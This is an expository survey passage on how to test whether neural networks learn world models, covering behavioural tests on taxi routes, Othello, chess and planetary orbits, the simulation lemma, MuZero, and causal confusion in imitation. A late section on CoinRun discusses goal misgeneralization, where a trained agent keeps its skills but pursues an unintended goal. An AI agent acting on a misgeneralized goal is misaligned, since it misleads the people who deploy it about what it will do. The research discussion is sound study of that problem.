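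Shai and colleagues tested their transformers only on the processes that had produced the training data. On other processes, the belief update could fail. In the rota example, suppose a new caretaker locks the door every day. After two locked mornings, a robot that still relies on the old rota gives zero probability to a third. When the door is locked again, the update formula divides by zero and gives no answer. A trained network would still output something, but the theory doesn't predict what.

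Richens and colleagues point out that researchers fit a probe to one agent in one environment and may have to retrain it if either changes. If the engineer's probe fails in a new building, the robot may no longer represent whether the door is locked, or it may represent this in a different pattern of activity. She could find out which by retraining the probe there. But even if the information is still present, the robot's frozen later layers would still respond to the old pattern, so it might drive to a locked door even though she could read "locked" in its activations.

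## Experiments that test the model through behaviour alone

Behavioural tests use only a network's outputs, so they don't depend on where or how the network stores a fact. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces one for networks that continue a sequence, such as a list of moves or a text. Richens and colleagues' algorithm also relies on behaviour alone, but its guarantee requires an agent that is competent at many goals. Vafa, Chen and colleagues' test has no such requirement, although whoever runs it must already know the environment's true rules.

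### Two histories, one state

The test applies to a *deterministic finite automaton*, a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules that determine which moves are possible in each state and where each move leads. Suppose the delivery robot's battery lasts for two deliveries.

| Battery | After a delivery | After a charge |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Half full | Full |
| Half full | Empty | Full |
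| Empty | (Impossible) | Full |

In these logs, D is a delivery and C is a charge, and every log starts with a full battery. The logs C and DC both end with a full battery, so the same continuations are possible after each. The logs C and D end in different states, and the continuation DD is possible after C but not after D, which leaves the battery only half full. The *Myhill-Nerode theorem*, a classic result about automata, guarantees that for any two different states, some continuation is possible from one but not the other, provided the automaton has no redundant states.

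Suppose a network trained on these logs has learned to count deliveries but ignores charging. It allows a delivery only if the log so far contains fewer than two deliveries. Every move it allows is possible, but it models the battery poorly, and three measures show how.

*Compression precision* compares two histories that end in the same state. A pair scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both histories, and 0 otherwise. The counting network scores 0 on C and DC because it allows DD after C but not after DC.

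*Distinction precision* uses two histories that end in different states. The tester lists the continuations that the network allows after the first history but not the second, stopping each one as soon as the difference appears. Precision is the share of these continuations that are actually possible after the first history and impossible after the second. For the histories C and D, the counting network's list up to three moves is DD, CDD and DCD. Only DD is a real difference. The other two are possible after both histories because charging refills the battery, so the precision is 1/3.

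*Distinction recall* is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces. DD is the only real difference here, and the network reproduces it, so its recall is 1. A network that allowed every move after every log would have perfect compression precision but a recall of 0, so the test needs both kinds of pairs.

Trained networks give nearly every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if its probability is above 0.01. They can't check every continuation, so for the compression test they sample 30. A pair of sequences fails if the model allows any of these continuations after one sequence but not the other.

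Earlier tests checked only whether the network's top-ranked next move was legal. The counting network would pass that test every time. Even a network that picks moves at random, with no information about the board, can score highly. In a version of Connect Four where two players fill seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, such a network makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole automaton if it is exactly right about the possible next moves after every history. But a network that is nearly always right may be far from recovering it.

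### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In their main experiment, the world was a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks never saw the map. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N" or "SW".

The researchers trained networks on three kinds of route. Shortest paths connected the two ends of a real taxi ride. "Noisy" shortest paths were the quickest routes after the researchers added imaginary traffic to the streets. Random walks started at random points and took random turns.

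| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no network was perfect. A probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activations at least 91 per cent of the time. On trips that weren't in its training data, the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time, so it worked well for giving directions.

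To find out whether the low scores mattered, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid, by the chance of a replacement at each step.

| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
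| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest paths averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about three routes in ten would include one. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single forced turn nearly always made the route fail. The streets were the same as in training, but the detours created new situations, because a taxi that always takes the shortest path is never on the wrong street.

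### What a low compression score means

For the random-walk network, compression precision was 100 per cent when the researchers compared only the next turn, and 50 per cent when they compared full continuations. The network therefore allowed the same next turns after two histories that ended at the same intersection, and the differences appeared only in later turns.

But the full test is also very strict. If the continuations averaged 50 turns, the test would check each pair of histories on 1,500 turns, and half of the pairs would fail if disagreements occurred on just one turn in about 2,200. A low score could come from a badly wrong map or from rare mistakes.

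The result also depends on the threshold for counting a turn as allowed. At 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the random-walk network scores 0.79 for compression precision, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for recall. At 0.000001, compression precision rises to 0.99, but recall falls to 0.11 because many impossible turns then count as allowed. As Vafa and colleagues say, no threshold makes any of the networks perfect, but the random-walk network scores much better at some thresholds than at the one they chose. The recall of the other two networks never exceeds 0.34.

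Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes, adding a false street whenever a route required one. The random-walk network's map had streets at impossible angles that passed over other streets. When the researchers inserted random errors into true routes at the same rate, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

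Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*, having looked inside the random-walk network. They could identify the taxi's position from the network's activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they inserted the activation pattern for one intersection and gave the network a turn as input, the pattern for the correct next intersection increased more than any other for 77 per cent of streets. Changing the encoded position also changed the network's next move to suit the new position, so the network uses this information.

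Researchers trace the errors to moments when the network loses track of the taxi's location. The network's patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the correct intersection weakens, the pattern for a wrong one can replace it. This happens mostly when a taxi has driven a long way but is still far from its destination, which hardly ever occurs in the training data.

Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. The network represented the correct intersection at the end of both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the histories the same and moved the destination further away, compression precision fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score must therefore depend heavily on how hard the rest of the journey is. Strengthening the correct position signal throughout the journey raised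 precision from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under detours from 63 to 72 per cent.

This is good evidence that the random-walk network has a much better model of the streets than its behaviour suggests. Its mediated coupling to the street plan is strong, but the network is less reliable at tracking the taxi's current position, which it has to work out as it drives. The finding doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections to the same standard.

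Other researchers have tried to improve the model by changing what the network learns to predict. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a network that also predicted its own next internal state reached a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi task, the highest of the four methods compared. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once also helps.

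### Skilled games and random games

Vafa and colleagues applied the same measures to two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. Other researchers had already used probes to read the network's internal representation of the board.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% forced moves |
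|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

Both networks trained on games played under the same rules, so the difference must come from the sample of games. Skilled players avoid most legal moves, so predicting their moves rarely requires distinguishing an illegal move from a bad one. Random play visits many more positions and includes every kind of move.

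The championship network had also learned from far fewer games, but the taxi experiment suggests that the amount of training data isn't the whole explanation. The network trained on noisy shortest paths was much larger than the one trained on shortest paths and saw ten times as many routes, but it did no better on compression and hardly better on distinction. A network of the same large size trained on random walks did far better.

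In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on random or skilled chess games and had a program play against them. The program always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. It provoked illegal moves from all 24 networks, even though those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time on ordinary games. This method avoids the earlier test's probability threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity consider arbitrary.

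The program succeeded 97 per cent of the time against a network trained to predict the next move in 10 million random games, but in just under 40 per cent of games against one trained in the same way on 16 million human games. The researchers suspected that the second network did better because its moves were leading to familiar positions, so they began its games with random legal moves. After 60 of these, the program succeeded 86 per cent of the time.

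The human-game network was therefore less reliable than it had first seemed, but the program still beat the network trained on random games more often. Random data doesn't always produce the better model, at least when the other dataset is large. These results are a reason to test a delivery robot after unusual sequences of events, because a robot that avoids mistakes will rarely show what it does after making one.

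### Testing how a network learns

The measures described so far test the network without further training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) train the network further on small new tasks and observe how it generalises. A few examples fit many rules, and a network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some of these rules rather than others. If a network's knowledge is organised by the state of the world, the way it generalises should also depend on that state.

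In the battery example, an engineer would give each battery state a random label, perhaps 1 for full, 0 for half full and 1 for empty. She would train a copy of the network on 100 labelled logs and use it to label new ones. She would do this 100 times, each time with new random labels and a fresh copy of the network. One score measures whether logs that end in the same state get the same label, and the other whether logs that end in different states get labels that vary independently. Both scores are 1 for a perfect network and 0 for an uninformative one.

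A transformer trained on moves along a line of five positions always predicted a legal next move, but scored only 0.48 for treating identical states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. In the battery example, such a network would tend to treat a full battery and a half-full one alike, since both allow a delivery or a charge next.

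The random-walk taxi network also groups intersections with the same legal turns, as Beckmann and colleagues found, but it still distinguishes them. The grouping helps because, when the network confuses one intersection with another, its next turn is often still legal. Grouping states by their legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model.

Vafa and colleagues argue that their scores predict how well a network adapts to useful new tasks, such as judging which player has more discs on the board. They combine the two scores into one ratio and report the size of its correlation with accuracy on three such tasks (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but not the sign. Recalculating the correlations from their published scores gives the same figures, all negative, so networks with a higher ratio adapted worse. The main cause is one untrained network, whose almost random answers count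 as telling states apart. Training on games also raised the Othello transformer's accuracy on the disc-counting task from 75 to 96 per cent without improving either of its scores. The probe may still show how a network generalises, but these results don't support using it to predict performance.

### Planets without gravity

The best-known use of the probe concerns planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded as lists of positions. It predicted orbits extremely well, even in solar systems it had not seen ($R^2$ above 0.9999). Newton's law explains these orbits by a force

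$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The researchers trained the network further on small tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones. They also trained it to predict the force itself, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems the program found five different formulas, including

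$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

They conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But the search program always returns some formula, so it will return different formulas for different samples if the predictions follow no simple law. The result shows that the network didn't generalise by Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network contains five other laws.

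The task is also difficult because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's mass, so the network can't infer that mass from the positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by revealing the force at two moments in each test orbit. They also repeated the probe with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network still did badly.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. They gave their own transformers the coordinates as plain numbers, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions each transformer took as input.

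| Past positions visible | Force, readable by probe ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse, readable by probe ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network computed something close to Newton's force when it had a short memory, but with a long one it fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler had done, and made more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and kept the sun's mass fixed, which makes the force easier to find, so their success doesn't show that these networks would pass the test the earlier one failed.

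The ellipse network is an accurate world model of the orbits in its training data. It would probably fail if a passing star disturbed those orbits, whereas a network that calculated forces might still predict them if it could take the new star into account. Liu and colleagues expect an advantage of this kind but didn't test it. The ellipse network's lack of a force law is a fault only if it will have to handle such a change.

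### Large language models

Most of these networks are small and have learned from only one kind of sequence, so large language models may not fail in the same ways. Size alone also doesn't reliably predict how well a network will perform. On the taxi task with detours, Beckmann and colleagues found that a network with as many layers as the original random-walk network, but a quarter of its width, reached 78 per cent of destinations, compared with 63 per cent for the original.

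Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models in 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 on compression precision. The highest score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 (110B). As in the taxi test, a single reasoning error is enough to fail a pair of clue sets.

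In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked them to predict the force at the rest. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had trained on a great deal of text about physics but evidently did not apply that knowledge here. The experiment was smaller than the full probe and covered five solar systems. Developers have since released stronger models, and these results don't show how those would do. Neither experiment let the models gather evidence by acting, as interactive tests of language-model agents do.

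### Worlds whose rules nobody has written down

All of these tests compare a network with known rules. The compression and distinction measures require a finite automaton, while the chess method needs only a way to check whether a move is legal. An engineer could write down the rules for a battery, but probably not for everything that happens in an office.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) tries to avoid this requirement by checking whether a language model responds consistently to prompts with the same intent. Consistency is easier to measure, but a model can be consistently wrong. For example, the robot with the frozen estimate of the caretaker's habits would give the same answer in both the old building and the new one, whatever its history.

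Even when the rules are known, a score applies only to those rules. If the owners fit a battery that lasts for three deliveries, the engineer has to write down the new rules and rerun the test.

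## Experiments in which a fixed model meets a changed environment

An engineer who has measured the errors in a robot's model can use the *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, to bound how much those errors can hurt the robot's performance. The lemma compares two environments that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities, such as the real building and the robot's model of it, or the training building and the deployment building.

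### From wrong predictions to lost performance

Suppose the robot earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, discounted by a factor of $g$ for each step of delay. A policy's *value*, its expected total reward, is then at most $1/(1-g)$. Let $e$ be the one-step error in total variation, meaning the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If the model has the rewards right, it misjudges the value of a policy by at most

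$$\frac{g\,e}{(1-g)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is too high when $g$ is close to 1. They derive the exact worst case,

$$\frac{1}{1-g}-\frac{1}{1-g(1-e)}.$$

The table gives both figures for an error of $e = 0.01$.

| Discount | Highest possible value | Limit from the lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
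| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

In the worst case, the real robot earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model includes a 1 per cent chance at each step that it will break down for good. Under the model, the robot has only a 37 per cent chance of still running after 100 steps. The lemma's limit is higher because it adds another 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100 per cent.

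Most mistakes do less harm. If each imaginary breakdown lasted only one step, the model's value estimate would be off by about 1 out of 100 at $g = 0.99$.

The lemma concerns a single policy, but the robot also uses its model to choose between policies. The model may overestimate a bad policy and underestimate the best one, so the robot's real shortfall can be up to twice the error in evaluating a single policy. At $g = 0.99$, that is nearly all the reward it could have earned.

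It also matters where the errors are. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the misjudgement as a sum of one-step errors, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. Errors about the west wing add nothing to this sum if the robot never goes there, but they count once a manager sends it there. The paper argues that the lemma's dependence on task length is unavoidable, so improvements have to come from how developers train the model.

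### Planners that exploit a model's mistakes

A planner chooses the action its model predicts will turn out best, so it tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. Suppose ten routes to an office all take three minutes, and the model's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of half a minute. The route that looks fastest will appear to take 2.2 minutes on average. With a hundred routes, it will appear to take 1.7. This does no harm while the routes are equally good, but if the model leaves out a glass partition, the route through the partition will look like a shortcut.

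Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved a guarantee for policies that an agent improves inside a learned model. The guarantee weakens as the model's error grows and as the new policy differs more from the one that collected the data. Taken literally, it implies that the agent should not use the model at all. They then measured how fast the error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly for models with more training data. This result let them justify using the model for a few steps at a time.

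The method starts each imagined run, or *rollout*, from a state the agent has actually visited and follows the model for only a few steps, which gives errors little time to build up. It also uses several networks and picks one at random for each step, so the policy can't rely on the mistakes of any single network.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit of a model. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. On a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match a model-free method's performance after 3 million. Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation and found little. Predicted and real returns were closely correlated on Hopper, and on other tasks the models tended to underestimate real returns. Planners don't always exploit their models, at least when rollouts are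 short. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still teaches this method and describes real experience as an essential anchor, even when imagined steps outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times.

If the real states used to start short rollouts all come from the training building, the rollouts keep the policy close to that building, even if the robot will work somewhere else. A robot that replans after every camera image gets some of the same benefit in use, because errors about its position can't accumulate. But each new plan still relies on the same rules for how doors and corridors behave, and if those rules are out of date, observing the current state again won't correct them.

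### Lookahead through a language model

Planning with a bad enough model can be worse than not planning. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, tested this in a small simulation of a software team. The state included the work backlog, the number of bugs and the amount of "technical debt" (the extra work created by earlier shortcuts). The score after 12 steps was the work shipped, minus the bugs and half of the debt.

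One planner predicted future states by running a program that reproduced the simulation's rules exactly. Another used a small language model to predict each next state from a description of the same rules.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Looks three steps ahead with the correct program | 7.5 |
| Follows a simple rule without a model | 5.0 |
| Acts at random | 3.8 |
| Looks two steps ahead with the language model | 0.0 |

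The score of zero has more than one possible cause. When the software couldn't read the language model's reply as a state, it treated the action as having no effect, and the researchers didn't record how often this happened. They argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on it. That is fair in practice, since anyone who plans this way will also get unreadable replies, but the experiment can't show that wrong predictions alone caused the score. The language model's planner also looked one fewer step ahead because it was slow. The experiment used a single toy world and a small model, and the lead author works for the company that publishes the software.

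The researchers also trained simpler models on 10,000 recorded transitions. Planning scored −7.4 with a linear model, −2.6 with a small neural network, and 5.7 with a lookup table. When tested on quantities ten times larger than those in training, none of the trained models predicted any transition exactly, whereas the program predicted all of them.

The program had an advantage because the researchers had supplied the rules in words. It also kept working because the rules stayed the same.

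### Models that are right only for the task

A model can also be wrong about the environment and still support perfect decisions. Suppose a lift lets the delivery robot out at the east and west ends of the next floor equally often, at random, and the office is two minutes from either end. A model that always predicts the east end will be wrong about the robot's location half the time, but its estimate of the delivery time will always be correct.

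Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Let $v$ be a function that assigns a number to each state, such as the future reward expected from there. For a policy $\pi$, the *Bellman update* turns it into a new function,

$$(T_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+g\sum_{s'}P_{ss'}(a)\,v(s')\Big],$$

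which adds the immediate reward to the discounted average of $v$ over the next states. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them. The robot's model of the lift passes for any function that gives both ends of the floor the same number.

Now suppose the office moves to a room one minute from the east end and five from the west. The lift route takes three minutes on average, but the model predicts one. If a ramp would get the robot there in two minutes, it will still choose the lift and lose a minute per delivery on average. More practice with the office in its old location couldn't have prevented this, because the mistake never affected any prediction checked during training.

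Adding policies and functions rules out more of these mistakes. A function that is 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else isolates the probability of reaching that state. So a model that has the correct rewards and gives the correct update for every policy and function must also have every transition probability right.

Grimm and colleagues deliberately avoid that extreme. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it for what helps with planning, and in their experiments such models compare favourably with conventional ones. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise describes these models' ability to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task as a strength, which holds as long as developers know what the task will be.

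Even the values may be wrong in practice. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that the usual training methods for value-aware models don't always recover the correct model or the correct values, and they proposed corrections. They also found that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values accurately, but that learning a calibrated stochastic one still has advantages.

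### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known agent of this type. It learns a model of a game without access to the rules and uses that model to search through possible sequences of moves. The model is trained to predict rewards, values and MuZero's own choices, but not the next board or screen.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that turned the model's internal states into pictures, to see what the model contained. In Go and in Gomoku, a game of five in a row, the pictures matched the real board well but blurred after many imagined moves. In three Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball or the ghosts often blurred or disappeared, especially beyond the five steps that the model was unrolled in training. The pictures were also worse for positions from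 early in training, which the final network rarely encountered.

Bad pictures of the board didn't always lead to bad value estimates. In Gomoku, the search often continued after one player had won, which produced impossible positions. The model's estimate of who would win still stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. In Go, the model's overestimates and underestimates of value partly cancelled when the search averaged over many positions.

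This cancelling has limits. A larger search improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined the value estimates of MuZero's learned model in two simple control tasks and Breakout. The estimates for MuZero's own behaviour were nearly exact for a few steps ahead, but the errors grew with the number of steps. The errors were also larger for action sequences that MuZero rarely took.

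MuZero's search normally concentrates on moves that a second network rates as promising. He and colleagues made the search treat all moves alike. They also replaced MuZero's estimates of distant positions with random continuations, which made the test harsher than normal play. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in Breakout and in Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. The second network's ratings apparently keep the search in the region where the model is accurate.

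He and colleagues didn't change the environments, but their result suggests what might happen if someone did. When familiar actions stop working, an agent has to consider unfamiliar ones, and its model predicts those worst. If the delivery robot has always used the door, its model may be of very little use the first time it needs another route.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero in changed environments. In Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, they trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. MuZero did better than a similar agent without a model. Training its model to also predict images or its own later internal states improved the results further. These methods helped less in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, when the arm had to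 perform tasks it hadn't been trained on.

In these experiments, new tasks were harder than new surroundings, whereas the theorems of Richens and colleagues imply that new surroundings require more knowledge. The two results are compatible because the theorems cover a much wider range of changes than the new Procgen levels, which came from the same generator as the old ones and followed the same rules.

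A narrow range of experience can have the same effect as a narrow training target. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) tested Dreamer, an agent whose model learns to predict observations, on a simulated cheetah. After collecting data only while learning to run forward, Dreamer did about as badly as random exploration at running backward and at flipping in either direction. An agent that had explored without any task did well on all of them. Dreamer's model was trained to predict more than the value of running forward, but its data contained little besides running forward.

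### Randomised simulators

Roboticists who train policies in simulation rarely know exactly how the real floor, motors and cameras will behave. Many therefore vary these properties between simulated runs, a method called *domain randomisation*, hoping that the real properties will fall within the simulated range. Anand and colleagues note that research on moving policies from simulators to real robots has found diverse training data critical.

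A robot can transfer successfully from simulation to a real building without its model coming to match that building. Suppose the robot's stopping distance varies from half a metre to two metres across the simulated floors, and the robot can't sense which floor it is on. It can learn to brake two metres before every obstacle. It will then stop in time in the real building, but it would brake at the same point on any other floor, so its coupling to the floor's friction is zero. The policy works because it leaves enough room to stop on any floor in the simulated range, though it wastes some time on floors with good grip.

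Tolerance isn't always available. Suppose the simulated caretakers lock the door with every frequency from 0 to 1 equally often. A robot without memory does best, on average, if it always tries the door, which takes 2.5 minutes. If the real caretaker locks the door on nine mornings in ten, this robot averages 3.7 minutes, exactly as the frozen robot did after training with a single lenient caretaker. (With a memory, it could learn during the same training to count locked mornings and adapt during use.)

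Schwoebel and colleagues tested a related idea on language models. They trained the models to make diagnoses in simulated medical specialties, each with different links between diseases and symptoms, then tested the models on 20 new specialties. The smallest model improved from 37 to 66 per cent, while the largest went from 78 to 81 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance.

Both the number and the quality of the simulations mattered. On a harder set of specialties, a medium-sized model scored 48 per cent before training, less than that after training on only a few of them, and 59 per cent after training on 512. In another test with 256 specialties, the researchers replaced a growing share of the correct diagnoses with plausible wrong ones. Accuracy on new specialties fell from 35 per cent with no wrong diagnoses to 19 per cent when all of them were wrong, so variety did not make up for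 a completely inaccurate simulator.

Each test question listed the symptoms of the diseases in the new specialty. The fixed weights supplied the skill of using such a list and the prompt supplied the facts, so the match to the new specialty came from direct coupling. The new specialties were simulations, so this didn't test transfer to reality. On human-written puzzles, models trained on 128 solved 40 per cent of 60 new ones, compared with 6 per cent after training on scrambled answers. But training on one group of standard algorithms, such as sorting and graph search, didn't help with others, perhaps because the groups require few of the same skills.

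### Imitating an expert for the wrong reasons

Many robots learn by copying a person instead of by trial and error. Suppose someone drives the delivery robot by remote control while it records its camera images and the driver's commands. The command is the same as the previous one at 95 per cent of steps, so a network that ignores the camera and repeats the previous command will match the driver 95 per cent of the time. If that network then controls the robot, starting from a standstill in the mail room, the robot will never move, because its previous command will always be to stand still.

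The building is the same in training and in use, but the previous command comes from a different source. In training, it came from a driver who was watching the corridor, so it carried information about the corridor, whereas in use it comes from the network and carries none. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as a widespread form of *causal confusion*, in which an imitator relies on something that is correlated with the expert's actions but doesn't cause them.

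The term comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019). The paper's remedy is to train policies for many assumptions about which inputs cause the expert's actions, and then to find the right assumption by intervening. For example, an engineer could let one version of the robot drive with the camera but without the previous command, and see whether it reaches the office. This is selection among trained agents, so the limit on selection applies. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, so picking one supplies at most $n$ bits, but recordings of the driver can't provide those bits. De Haan and colleagues found evidence of the problem in natural settings but tested the remedy only in simpler artificial ones.

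More recent work gets the missing information from people. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in training but fails once somebody moves the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look while they perform a task and trains the imitator to attend to the same places. It reports that this also improves an earlier method that hides whole objects from the imitator at random. Gaze data helps if people look at what matters, but it can't reveal causes that they don't look at.

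Preferences can mislead an agent in a similar way. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which people compared pairs of attempts instead of demonstrating the task. The systems learned the wrong reward even from a great many comparisons. The error concerns what the robot should achieve, not how its surroundings behave.

### CoinRun and the wrong goal

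CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, provides the standard example of an agent that keeps its skill but not its goal when the environment changes. The player starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin without touching monsters or other hazards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places.

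The agent still ran and jumped to the end of the level, but it often missed the coin. In training, getting the coin and getting to the end had always earned the same reward, so the agent couldn't have learned from any number of such levels which one the designers meant. It handled the hazards of new levels well, but the goal it acted on didn't depend on what the designers wanted, because training would have been practically identical if they had wanted it to reach the wall and had put the reward there.

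A better world model wouldn't have solved this, because predicting the monsters' movements more accurately would only have helped the agent reach the wrong place more reliably. An engineer who watched the agent finish the new levels could correctly conclude that it copes with monsters and still be wrong about what it would do next.

However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the model from the goal, because the agent may have kept track of the coin without heading for it, or may have had no information about the coin at all. The boundary also depends on whether the world model includes rewards. In an agent like MuZero, whose model predicts rewards, the same mistake would be a false prediction that touching the wall earns a reward. Here, a world model covers only how the environment changes, so the fact that the level ends when the player touches the coin is part of the model, and the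 coin's value is part of the goal.

In the 2021 experiments, agents ran past the coin less often when more of their training levels had placed it at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that a modest amount of variety can be enough. An agent trained on levels with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth could find coins anywhere in the level. Varied training helps only if the designers think to vary the right feature of the environment.

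An agent may also get the missing information from the changed levels themselves. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained with the coin at the end of the level, then continued to learn, without rewards, on levels with the coin elsewhere. According to the paper, it learned to go for the coin. The new levels can show an agent that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but without rewards they can't show which one the designers care about. That preference has to come from how the designers built the learning method.

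## Experiments on agents that update their model while they run

An agent can use what it observes while deployed to correct an outdated world model, and it can store the correction in three places. The first is memory that lasts only until the run ends, such as the delivery robot's count of locked mornings or the day's events in a language model's prompt. The second is a set of notes or records that the agent keeps between runs and looks up when they seem relevant. The third is the weights, if the developers let training continue during use.

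All three provide direct coupling, but most experiments do not change the model's weights. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that changing a large language model's weights during use is expensive and can damage what the model learned before.

### Training an agent to learn on the job

Fixed weights can contain a procedure for learning. A robot with a memory can acquire one by training in many simulated buildings, where every frequency of locked mornings from 0 to 1 is equally common. After it has found the door locked on $s$ of $n$ mornings in a new building, the ideal Bayesian estimate is

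$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The robot's estimate of the probability that the door is locked starts at 1/2 and rises to 3/4 after it finds the door locked on two mornings. At that point the corridor looks faster. But the robot learns nothing about the lock while it takes the corridor, so if it will work in the building for years, it should sometimes try the door anyway.

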